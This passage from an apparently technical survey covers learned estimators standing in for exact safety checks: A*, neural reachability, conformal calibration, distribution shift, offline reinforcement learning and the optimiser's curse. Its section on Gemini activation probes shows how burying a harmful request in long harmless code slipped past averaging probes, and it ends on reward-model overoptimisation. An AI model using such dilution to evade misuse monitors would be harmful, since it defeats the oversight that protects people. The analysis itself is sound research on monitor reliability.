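Route finding is the simplest case. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A* (pronounced "A star"), a method for finding the cheapest path through a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. For each node n that it has reached, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

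Here g(n) is the lowest cost found so far for a route from the start to n, and the *heuristic* h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. A* keeps a list of nodes it has reached but not explored. At each step it takes the node with the smallest f from the list, stopping if that node is the goal and exploring it otherwise. If it finds a lower-cost route to a node it has already explored, it returns that node to the list.

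Let h*(n) be the true remaining cost. The heuristic is *admissible* if h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every node. Straight-line distance is admissible for road journeys, because no road is shorter than the straight line.

With an admissible heuristic, the first path that A* returns is the cheapest one. Suppose that the cheapest path costs C* and that A* is about to stop with a path that costs more. Some node n on the cheapest path is then still on the list, and A* has already found the cheapest way to it. For that node,

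f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = C*

The f of n is less than the goal's f, so A* has to explore n before it can stop. This holds however far h falls below the true cost, so poor underestimates make A* explore more nodes but cannot change the result.

A single overestimate can make a search miss the cheapest path. Suppose the start S has links to A (cost 1) and B (cost 2), and A and B each have a link to the goal G (cost 2). The cheapest path, through A, costs 3, and the path through B costs 4.

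| Node | g | True remaining cost | f with correct estimates | f if h(A) is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With correct estimates, A* explores A first, reaches G at a cost of 3 and stops. With the overestimate, it explores B first, reaches G at a cost of 4 and stops because A still has an f of 5. The output doesn't show that a lower-cost path exists.

A\* keeps a weaker guarantee if the overestimates are limited. If h(n) never exceeds W · h*(n), for some W of at least 1, the node in the proof has f(n) ≤ g(n) + W · h*(n) ≤ W · C*, so A* cannot return a path that costs more than W · C*. In the example W is 2, and the path could have cost up to 6. The variant weighted A* deliberately multiplies an admissible heuristic by W to save time. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality* (2019) presents evidence from 568 problems that the bound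 is often very loose. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove that the extra cost is at most the largest overestimate on the cheapest path, which is 2 in the example. Both bounds depend on the worst overestimate, whereas training reduces an average error.

Futuhi and Sturtevant used Rubik's Cube to measure the effect of training. They started with a table of the number of moves needed to place seven of the cube's twelve edge pieces, ignoring the others. Ignoring pieces can only make the puzzle easier, so the table is admissible. It has 511 million entries and takes up 255 megabytes. They compared three ways of compressing it about 70-fold.

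| Compressed version | Average estimate (full table: 8.51) | Entries overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller table that keeps the lowest value of each group of entries | 6.83 | None |
| Network with an ordinary loss | 8.44 | 1.4%, or about 7 million |
| Network with a loss that favours underestimates | 7.45 | 0.002%, or about 10,000 |

The smaller table loses the most information, but every error is an underestimate. Both networks guide the search better but lose that guarantee. For another table, of the corner pieces, the one-sided loss left an error rate of 3 in 10 million. Futuhi and Sturtevant call that network fully admissible, but it is still wrong on about 26 of the table's 88 million entries. A computer could check every entry, find those 26 and store corrections for them, much as Christensen and colleagues did with their collision-avoidance networks. This is not possible when the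 full table is too large to compute.

### The sign of a value function

In control problems, the harmless error is to accept too few states as safe, and the dangerous one is to accept too many.

The value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives the correct set. In continuous time, V(x, t) is the margin ℓ that the controller can guarantee from time t to the end of the period T against any disturbance, such as wind or a hostile vehicle. V is positive as long as the controller can still avoid a collision, so a *safety filter* lets an ordinary controller operate freely while V is positive and takes over with the best avoiding action when V falls to zero.

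As with the aircraft, each added dimension multiplies the size of the grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) checked its results for two vehicles on a grid with 101 values per dimension. The two-vehicle encounter has three dimensions when described by relative position and heading, and six when each vehicle has its own position and heading. Adding a third vehicle raises the six dimensions to nine, which would require about 10¹⁸ grid points at the same resolution.

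DeepReach replaces the grid with a network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. It needs no labelled examples, because the true value function satisfies a known equation:

min { ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V = ℓ at time T

H is the fastest rate at which the controller can make V rise as the system moves, against the worst disturbance. At each point, at least one of the two terms is zero. If the first is zero, V stays constant when the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. If the second is zero, the margin is already at its smallest. Each training step samples random states and times, computes the left-hand side from the network's output and slopes, and penalises its distance from zero. Training starts at time T and works backward, as it does for Feng and colleagues.

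Bansal and Tomlin needed 16 hours on one graphics processor for the three-dimensional problem and 25 hours for a ten-dimensional one. In three dimensions, the network misclassified 0.43 percent of the volume. They also solved a nine-dimensional problem in which one vehicle pursues two others. The usual shortcut is to analyse the vehicles in pairs, which misses states where the pursuer can drive the other two into each other. The network found such states, correcting errors that the shortcut makes on the dangerous side.

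Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge, however, that a network's inevitable errors make it hard to give any guarantee. Their mean squared error in three dimensions was about 0.0001, so an error of 0.01 is typical. An error of that size makes no difference where the true value is 0.5, but it can raise a true value of −0.004 to an estimate of 0.006. The filter then treats an unsafe state as safe and leaves the ordinary controller in charge, although even the best action might no longer prevent a collision. The system may also encounter such states more often than their small volume suggests, because the filter does nothing until the system has reached the boundary of the safe set.

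DeepReach's errors are not confined to the safe side. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that its estimate was too high, which is the dangerous direction, in 34 percent of states in three dimensions and 53 percent in six. DeepReach accepted 0.2 percent of the unsafe states in three dimensions and 1.2 percent in six. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) argues that this kind of training is biased towards the dangerous side. It proves that, without disturbances, a function can satisfy the equation everywhere except on creases of zero volume and still lie above the true value, but never below it. A random sample of training points would almost never land on such a crease. The *ConDR* measurements, which included disturbances, show no consistent bias of this kind.

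### Shifting the threshold

Requiring more than a positive estimate can restore a guarantee. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) accepts a state only if its estimated value is above a threshold δ, the highest estimate that the network gives to any state from which its own controller fails. No controller can save an unsafe state, so every unsafe state is among these failures and none has an estimate above δ. Some rejected states might be safe under a better controller, but rejecting them is an error on the safe side.

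Finding δ exactly would require a simulation from every state, so they approximate it by sampling.

1. Draw N random states from those that the current threshold accepts.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each of them.
3. If any simulation ends in a failure, raise the threshold to the highest estimate among the failed states and go back to step 1.
4. If there are no failures, keep the threshold.

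This is a form of *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with the same condition on a random sample. The required sample size follows from a short calculation. If more than a fraction ε of the accepted states led to failure, the chance of drawing N states without a single failure would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this chance below β, N must be at least

ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/β) / ε

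For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, that comes to 36,823 simulations. Lin and Bansal used a more general formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which gives 75,683. Their procedure took three or four rounds, and each round is another chance to pass by luck, but the total chance is still negligible, at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Raising the confidence by lowering β requires few extra simulations, because N grows with the logarithm of 1/β, but lowering ε requires many more. With ε at one in a million, even the simpler formula gives about 37 million.

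The shift can shrink the safe set. It removed 0 and 10 percent of the states that the network had classified as safe in two three-dimensional problems, and 26 percent in a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles. Of another million simulations started from the remaining nine-dimensional set, 5 ended in a collision.

One region with large errors can make the loss much larger, because the same δ applies everywhere. Lin and Bansal demonstrated this with a network they had deliberately undertrained. Its errors were concentrated around one heading but raised δ to 0.37 for all headings, in a problem where the obstacle's radius was only 0.25. They then trained another network to predict where the errors were, sorted the states into ten groups and calculated a threshold for each. This increased the size of the recovered safe set by 35 percent.

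A single rare failure can also force a large shift. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures and weaken the guarantee accordingly. If k of N simulations fail, they choose ε so that

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. In the nine-dimensional problem, lowering the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999 to 99.974 percent enlarged the accepted set from 56 to 81 percent of the state space. The accepted set grew by 45 percent, while the permitted share of unsafe states rose 26-fold, from 0.001 to 0.026 percent.

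### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* gives the same bound through a ranking argument, and it works for any estimator whose errors can be measured on a sample. Suppose engineers compute the exact value for 999 calibration states and record the gap for each. They then subtract the tenth-largest gap from every future estimate. If the next state comes from the same source as the calibration states, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The corrected estimate is too high only if the new gap is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 1 percent. This calculation does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

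The 1 percent is an average over possible calibration samples, and an unlucky sample can give a worse rate. For control problems, Lin and Bansal rank states by the margin the learned controller achieves in simulation and calculate how much the result can vary with the sample. With 731 failures in about 3.7 million simulations, they can be 90 percent confident that at least 99.979 percent of the accepted states are safe.

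Both methods assume that the states in use resemble the calibration states. A guarantee that at most 0.1 percent of states drawn uniformly from the accepted set are unsafe allows all the unsafe ones to lie in a narrow band near the set's boundary, where a safety filter intervenes most. If this band makes up 1 percent of the set, one state in ten within it could be unsafe. Lin and Bansal also simulated vehicles without wind or opponents, and left worst-case disturbances to future work. Their result bounds the volume of unsafe states, whereas the original value function guarantees safety from each accepted state against every permitted disturbance.

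### Proofs for every accepted state

A guarantee for every state requires a condition that a computer can prove without simulating whole trajectories. *Control barrier functions* provide one. A barrier function B is at least zero on a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. At every state in the set, some permitted action u must satisfy

∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α · B(x)

where f gives the system's rate of change and α is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which B changes. As B approaches zero, the permitted rate of decline also approaches zero, so the system can always stay inside the set. B does not have to describe the largest possible safe set, and any function that meets the condition throughout its set is sound. A network trained to act as B satisfies it only approximately, at the points that training happened to sample, so a separate program has to check the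 rest.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) carried out such proofs for a closely related condition in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. Every state their network accepts must be safe now, and one step of a fixed backup controller from there must lead to another accepted state. Repeating the step therefore keeps the system safe indefinitely. They searched for regions where the network broke the condition, retrained it on examples from those regions, and then ran an exhaustive check similar in purpose to Reluplex.

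The proofs covered systems with two to six dimensions and networks with two layers of 32 units. Of the states from which the backup controller is safe, the final networks accepted on average 97 percent for a pendulum, 70 percent for a robot arm and 45 percent for a pole balanced on a cart. The proofs are about a second network that imitates how the system moves under the backup controller. They apply to the system itself only if the imitation is exact in every accepted state, which Clement and colleagues assume.

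Methods for higher dimensions give less assurance that errors fall on the safe side. Givens and colleagues train the network towards a slightly pessimistic version of the equation, whose exact solution never exceeds the true value. They also cap the network's output at the present margin, as some of Derajić's networks do. The estimate still exceeded the true value in 4 percent of states in three dimensions and 1 percent in six.

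Jang and Xiao take a similar approach with a network that takes nearby obstacles as input, so it needs no retraining when they move. The network can handle up to six obstacles at a time. If there are more, the program replaces pairs of them with a single disc that covers both. This replacement can only make the estimate more cautious, but the network's own errors could make it less cautious.

| | Dimensions | Guarantee for the finished network |
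|---|---|---|
| Clement and colleagues | 2 to 6 | Every accepted state stays safe, if the learned model of motion is exact |
| Lin and Bansal | 3 to 9 | At most 0.1% of the accepted volume is unsafe, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Givens and colleagues | 3 to 13 | A sampled limit on how far the network breaks the safety condition, valid for 99% of states |
| Jang and Xiao | 3 and 10 | None from the training method, which only aims at a sound solution |

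### When caution makes a system useless

One-sided estimates are often criticized because an estimator can easily be safe by refusing everything. A heuristic of zero at every node is admissible, but it gives A* no information about where the goal is. Lin and Bansal had the same problem with a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones. When they required 99.99 percent of the accepted states to be safe, no threshold left any states. They could accept 19 percent of the state space only after retraining the network on simulated outcomes, with far more weight on optimistic errors. Rejecting a state is also not always safe, since a rocket in the air has to land somewhere.

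Extreme caution can even cause collisions. In one test by Givens and colleagues, a network trained without a term that rewards accepting states classified everything as unsafe. It never labeled an unsafe state as safe, but vehicles that used it as a safety filter collided in 34.8 percent of runs, compared with 17.8 percent without a filter. Because every state was classified as unsafe, the filter was always in control, and it chose its avoiding actions from the slopes of a value function that had learned almost nothing about where the danger was.

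Clement and colleagues' filter was more useful, though it overrode the ordinary controller in 58 percent of steps in simulated races around obstacles. The car had no collisions in five runs with the filter, but it collided in all five with the ordinary controller alone and in four with the backup controller alone. Five runs are little evidence, since a filter that failed in 45 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all five. The filter also braked whenever the car's predicted state was outside the accepted set, so the proof does not explain all of its success.

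A more cautious estimator need not intervene much more often. In the three-dimensional pursuit problem, the full method of Givens and colleagues had no collisions and intervened in 5.5 percent of steps, while DeepReach had a collision rate of 4.6 percent and intervened in 5.4 percent of steps. Raising the threshold of the older networks could also eliminate collisions, but only with 60 to 80 percent more interventions than the new method needed. A higher threshold rejects more states everywhere, including where the estimate was already accurate, whereas training can move the boundary mainly where it was wrong.

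The advantage was smaller in harder problems. In six dimensions, against an opponent using a learned strategy, the new method still had collisions in 7.8 percent of runs, compared with 9.8 percent for DeepReach and 16 percent without a filter. Givens and colleagues had verified that every run began in a safe state, so the exact value function could have prevented nearly all of these collisions. The network accepted only 0.06 percent of unsafe states as safe, but avoiding a collision also depends on choosing the right action at every step.

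## Inputs unlike those the estimator was trained on

Lin and Bansal's guarantees cover only states from the same source as their calibration sample. Any error rate measured on test data has the same limitation. *Distribution shift* is a difference between an estimator's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers.

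When an estimator replaces an exact check, the most relevant case is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, busier airspace makes some aircraft positions more common, but it does not affect whether two aircraft in given positions can still avoid each other. After such a change, an exact check is still right about every input it covers, but a very accurate estimator can become very inaccurate.

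### Two bounds on the new error

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training and q(x) its probability in use. Let L(x) be the loss on x, on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The *total variation distance* TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of inputs. It limits how much the average loss can rise:

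new error − old error = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) · L(x) ≤ TV(p, q)

The sum is largest, and equals the total variation distance, when the loss is 1 on every input that has become more common and 0 on all others. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives this distance as the simplest bound in the literature. If the correct answers also change, the bound needs another term.

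Another bound uses C, the largest value of the ratio q(x)/p(x):

new error = Σ (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) · L(x) ≤ C · old error

This one needs no upper limit on the loss, so it also works for squared errors, as in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

Suppose an estimator is wrong on every input in a region that makes up 0.1 percent of its training data and right everywhere else, so its training error is 0.1 percent. If half the inputs in use come from that region, the error rate is 50 percent. Both bounds allow for this, since the total variation distance is 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499 and the ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500. The bounds differ for other shifts from the same training error.

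| Inputs in use | Total variation bound | Ratio bound |
|---|---|---|
| Half come from a region with 0.1% of the training data | 50% | 50% |
| All come from one half of the training distribution | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% come from a region absent from the training data | 1.1% | None (C is infinite) |

Both bounds can be far too pessimistic because neither depends on where the errors are. If the same 0.1 percent of errors were spread evenly over all inputs, the first shift in the table would not change the error rate.

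The bounds are also hard to apply. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that finite samples are not enough to estimate the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions. The ratio is more practical, since weighting each labelled example by q(x)/p(x) gives an unbiased estimate of the new error. But in the example, every input from the rare region would count 500 times, and a test set of 2,000 inputs would contain only two of them on average. About one test set in seven would contain none, giving an estimated error of zero. Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the ratio has an upper limit or that its exact value is known, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

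### Shift that the system causes itself

Some shifts occur because the environment changes, as when a robot enters a building with narrower corridors than any in its training data, or users start pasting entire programs into a chatbot. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such changes from a shift that occurs even in an unchanged environment, when a learned policy reaches states that are rare or absent in its data. If a controller makes mistakes in 1 percent of familiar states, the chance of at least one mistake in the sixty decisions of a one-minute ACAS Xu encounter is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 percent. After a mistake, the controller may be in states where the 1 percent figure no longer applies.

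An estimator's inputs can become unlike its training data over months. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts when machines need maintenance. Engineers act on the predictions, and their repairs change the data that the model receives.

Changes in the world have no particular tendency to hit an estimator's weak points. Shifts that a system causes often do, because it prefers actions whose estimates are too high. (An attacker can produce such inputs on purpose.)

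### Values for actions that nobody took

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system through rewards. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the system learns only from a fixed record of what people or other programs did and cannot try anything itself. Developers use it where trial and error would be dangerous or slow. Here the shift begins during training, as the usual update for a value network shows:

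1. Take one recorded step, consisting of a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Query the network for its value Q(s′, a′) for each action a′ that would be possible in s′.
3. Compute the target y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.
4. Adjust the network so that Q(s, a) moves closer to y.

The problem arises in step 2, because the record usually contains only one or a few of the possible actions in s′. Suppose every recorded driver braked at a certain bend and nobody swerved. Braking there has a true value of 10 and swerving has a true value of −100, but without any data on swerving, the network happens to output 14 for it. The maximum is then 14, so with no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the target for the previous state is 13.86 when it should be 9.9. The next updates carry the error to earlier states.

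The error can also grow with each update, because all the values come from the same parameters and raising Q(s, a) may also raise the output for swerving. If that output always stays 10 percent above Q(s, a), each round of updates multiplies both by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, and after 100 rounds they are about 5,000 times as large. A low training loss would not rule this out, since the loss compares the network's outputs with targets computed from its own outputs.

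A system that can act would try swerving, observe the result and correct the estimate. Overestimates can even be useful in that setting because they encourage exploration. Offline, nothing corrects them. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem *extrapolation error* and demonstrated it with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They trained a standard algorithm on three fixed or borrowed datasets:

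- a million steps from an agent that explored with large random variations in its actions,
- the experience of another agent with the same algorithm, which both agents learned from at the same time,
- a million steps from an expert agent.

In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The shared-experience result is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap was large in every trial. The only difference was that one of them had chosen the actions, so its mistakes showed up in the data. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later found similar failures on Atari games.

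To limit extrapolation error, Fujimoto and colleagues kept the agent close to the data. A separate network generates actions resembling the recorded ones, the agent may alter them slightly, and the value network chooses only among the results. In every task, this agent matched or outperformed the one that had collected the data. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, in a finite problem without randomness, a policy has no extrapolation error if and only if it stays within the recorded states and actions.

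### Pessimistic value estimates

Another remedy is to lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions. *Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

α · (average Q of the actions that the policy prefers − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − y)²

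The penalty pushes down the value of swerving and pushes up the value of braking until the recorded action wins. With a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is very likely to be at or below its true value. The amount of pessimism at each state is proportional to

Σ π(a) · (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and β(a) is that action's share of the data. This is the ratio of new to old probability again. The sum is zero for a policy that copies the data and 99 for one that always chooses an action found in 1 percent of the data.

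The method worked well by the standards of 2020. Trained on a mix of random and expert behaviour from a simulated walking robot, it scored 91 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. An ordinary algorithm scored 0.8, and imitating the data scored 0.7. Kumar and colleagues also compared the method's predicted values with the actual values in three Hopper tasks, and the predictions were too low by 7 to 43.

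The lower bound still does not provide a sound safety check, because it holds for the average over the policy's actions, and the estimated value of a single action can be too high. The proof also assumes that every action has some probability in the data. It covers tables and some simple networks, but the experiments used deep networks.

Pessimism lets the learner do nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover well, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains. Without it, the theory requires good coverage of every policy that the learner might consider. But pessimism also makes the learner avoid good actions when the data contain little information about them, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the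 share of random actions in its data increased.

In 2026 pessimism was still the dominant approach, but researchers had found several ways to do without an explicit penalty. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to a method similar to the 2018 remedy. An imitation network proposes actions and a value network ranks them. With this arrangement, even a plain value network with no pessimism performs well.

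In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train several models of the environment and then train the agent in them, often for 64 to 512 simulated steps at a time. The value target consists mostly of simulated rewards. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 multiplies an overestimate at the end of 256 steps by 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08, compared with 0.99 in a one-step update. Over 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic ones, with new records on seven, and it did best where the data were poor.

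The agent of Ni and colleagues gets part of its advantage from trying things out in use. In a toy problem with two slot machines, the data cover only one, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the other. Ni and colleagues' agent tries it briefly and keeps whichever seems better. Trying an unfamiliar action to see what it does is sensible with slot machines, but it is often too dangerous in a safety system.

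Methods that avoid unfamiliar actions can still fail. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) tests methods on a simulated humanoid navigating a giant maze. Implicit Q-learning, which was designed never to query unseen actions, reached the goal in 3 percent of attempts, as did a plain one-step method. A method that learned from the recorded outcomes of whole routes succeeded in 79 percent, and the newest method in 93 percent. One-step updates probably do poorly here because they must pass values back along a very long route, and each step can add an error.

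### A cheap monitor for Gemini

Companies that offer language models also have to watch for misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Another language model can read every request, but if it is about as capable as the first, this may double the cost. A cheaper option is an *activation probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the monitored model computes internally. The model computes these anyway to process a request, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now run in Gemini.

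The researchers trained most of their probes only on short requests. Security experts labelled the short attacks, which had fewer than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers made the long test prompts, which had up to about a million tokens, by surrounding short requests with large amounts of program code. An attack is still an attack with code around it, so only the inputs change.

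| Monitor | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe with 20 maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe selected by the team | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
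| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as monitor | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that attack tokens score 10, all others score −1, and the threshold is 0. A request of 1,000 attack tokens averages 10. If the same request is placed among 899,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to −0.99, which is below the threshold. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but it also computes an average, so a long prompt can still dilute the attack.

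Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59 percent of the time. This presumably happened to the probe with 20 maxima. Its false-alarm rate was only 1.1 percent on short, ordinary requests, and the data for choosing thresholds contained no long prompts that would have exposed the fault. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

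Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. Changing the probe's design was cheaper, but Kramár and colleagues had to know which shift to expect. They say that language models are inherently more robust to shift because they are more general. Their results only partly support this, since Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. The language model is not an exact check either, since even Flash missed one short attack in twelve.

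### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One response to these problems is for the estimator to flag unfamiliar inputs by reporting its uncertainty. The word "uncertainty" is used for several quantities that measure different things.

The simplest measure of an estimator's confidence is the distance between its score and the threshold. This distance shows how clearly an input falls on one side according to the patterns in the training data, but not whether that data included similar inputs. A linear classifier that gives 88 percent confidence for one input will give more than 99.9999 percent for an input ten times as far from the boundary, even if no training example was anywhere near it. Kramár and colleagues send a request to a language model when the probe's score is in a middle range, which reduces errors overall. But in the invented example, the hidden attack scores −0.99 and harmless code scores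 −1, so the attack would look clearly harmless.

A better measure is the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random parameters and learn from the same data. In the slot-machine problem, Ni and colleagues' networks agreed on the average payout of the familiar machine, even though individual payouts were random. Their disagreement was about ten times as large for the machine that was absent from the data. Disagreement therefore measures how weakly the data constrain the answers of networks of that kind, which is much closer to unfamiliarity.

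Comparing the networks' outputs fails to detect a mistake they all make, because disagreement reveals only the part of each network's error that the others do not share. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points. In an ensemble of 100 linear probes, all of them would probably classify a long attack as harmless, because each one computes an average. The flaw comes from their shared design, so adding more probes would not help.

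Kumar and colleagues tested ensembles of value networks on the three Hopper tasks, using the lowest estimate in the group as a cautious value.

| Task data | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | 3.7 million too high | 24,050 too high | 43 too low |
| Mixed | 15 million too high | 2,470 too high | 11 too low |
| Medium | 26 trillion too high | 885,000 too high | 7 too low |

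Larger groups helped, but the values remained useless. The feedback in training makes this an especially hard test, because even a small shared overestimate can grow with each round. Disagreement has worked better in a less demanding role. Ni and colleagues use it to stop a simulation when the environment models become unreliable, and their good results suggest that it tracks error reasonably well on average. But a benchmark score is also an average, so it can stay high despite occasional confident mistakes that would be unacceptable in a safety check.

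Engineers can also train a detector on the inputs alone to flag those that differ from the training data. They can set its threshold so that it flags, say, 1 percent of familiar inputs, but they cannot set the share of unfamiliar inputs it will miss, because they have no sample of those inputs. The detector is itself a learned estimator, so it too can fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

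Some shifts are easy to detect, but handling the flagged inputs can still take a lot of compute. A program can recognise a long prompt by counting its tokens and send it to a more compute-intensive monitor. But if 1 percent of requests have 900,000 tokens and the rest have 1,000, that monitor would have to read about 90 percent of all the text.

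## Choosing whatever the estimator scores highest

A planner that picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick options whose scores are too high, even when the inputs are familiar and the estimator's errors average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis as *The Optimizer's Curse*: the option with the highest estimated value turns out, on average, to be worth less than estimated. The same applies to a robot that ranks plans or a program that ranks a chatbot's responses.

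### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, all of which is error because every option's true value is zero.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives the general case. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate is at most v, then all n estimates are at most v with probability F(v)ⁿ. The mean of that distribution is the expected overestimate for the highest-scoring option.

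| Equal options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's overestimate, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The overestimate never exceeds √(2 ln n), which grows slowly, so searching 1,000 options inflates the score only about twice as much as searching ten. DeepReach's typical error in three dimensions was about 0.01. If such errors were independent and normal, a planner that picked the best of 1,000 equally good plans would overestimate its safety margin by about 0.03, even though estimates for randomly chosen plans would show no bias.

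The curse does not depend on equally good options or normally distributed errors. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most as high as B's, so W's gap (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B is the same option whatever the estimates are, so its gap averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. W's gap therefore averages zero or more.

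Equal options are the worst case, because the errors alone decide which one the planner picks. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their published *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation mistake that had made the original paper understate the effect. With Δ = 1, the planner picks the best option 73 percent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. With Δ = 2, the figures are 92 percent and 0.21.

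Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to shrink each estimate toward the mean. If true values are spread around a mean of zero with variance τ², and an estimate has error variance σ², the best guess at the true value is the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ² = 1, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6, so the second option is the better choice. When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged. The planner then makes the same choice as before, but the shrunken estimate can show that this choice may fall below the safety threshold. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs the two variances, or more generally the full probability distributions, which someone has to supply.

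### Overoptimising a reward model

*Best-of-n sampling* applies the same kind of selection to a chatbot. A language model writes n responses to a request, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning also favours high scores, but it does so by repeatedly adjusting the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure carefully how the true quantity changes as either kind of optimisation continues.

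Gao and colleagues needed a true quantity that they could compute as often as they liked, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

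They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which shows how far the optimised model π has moved from the original model π₀:

KL = average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over responses y drawn from π

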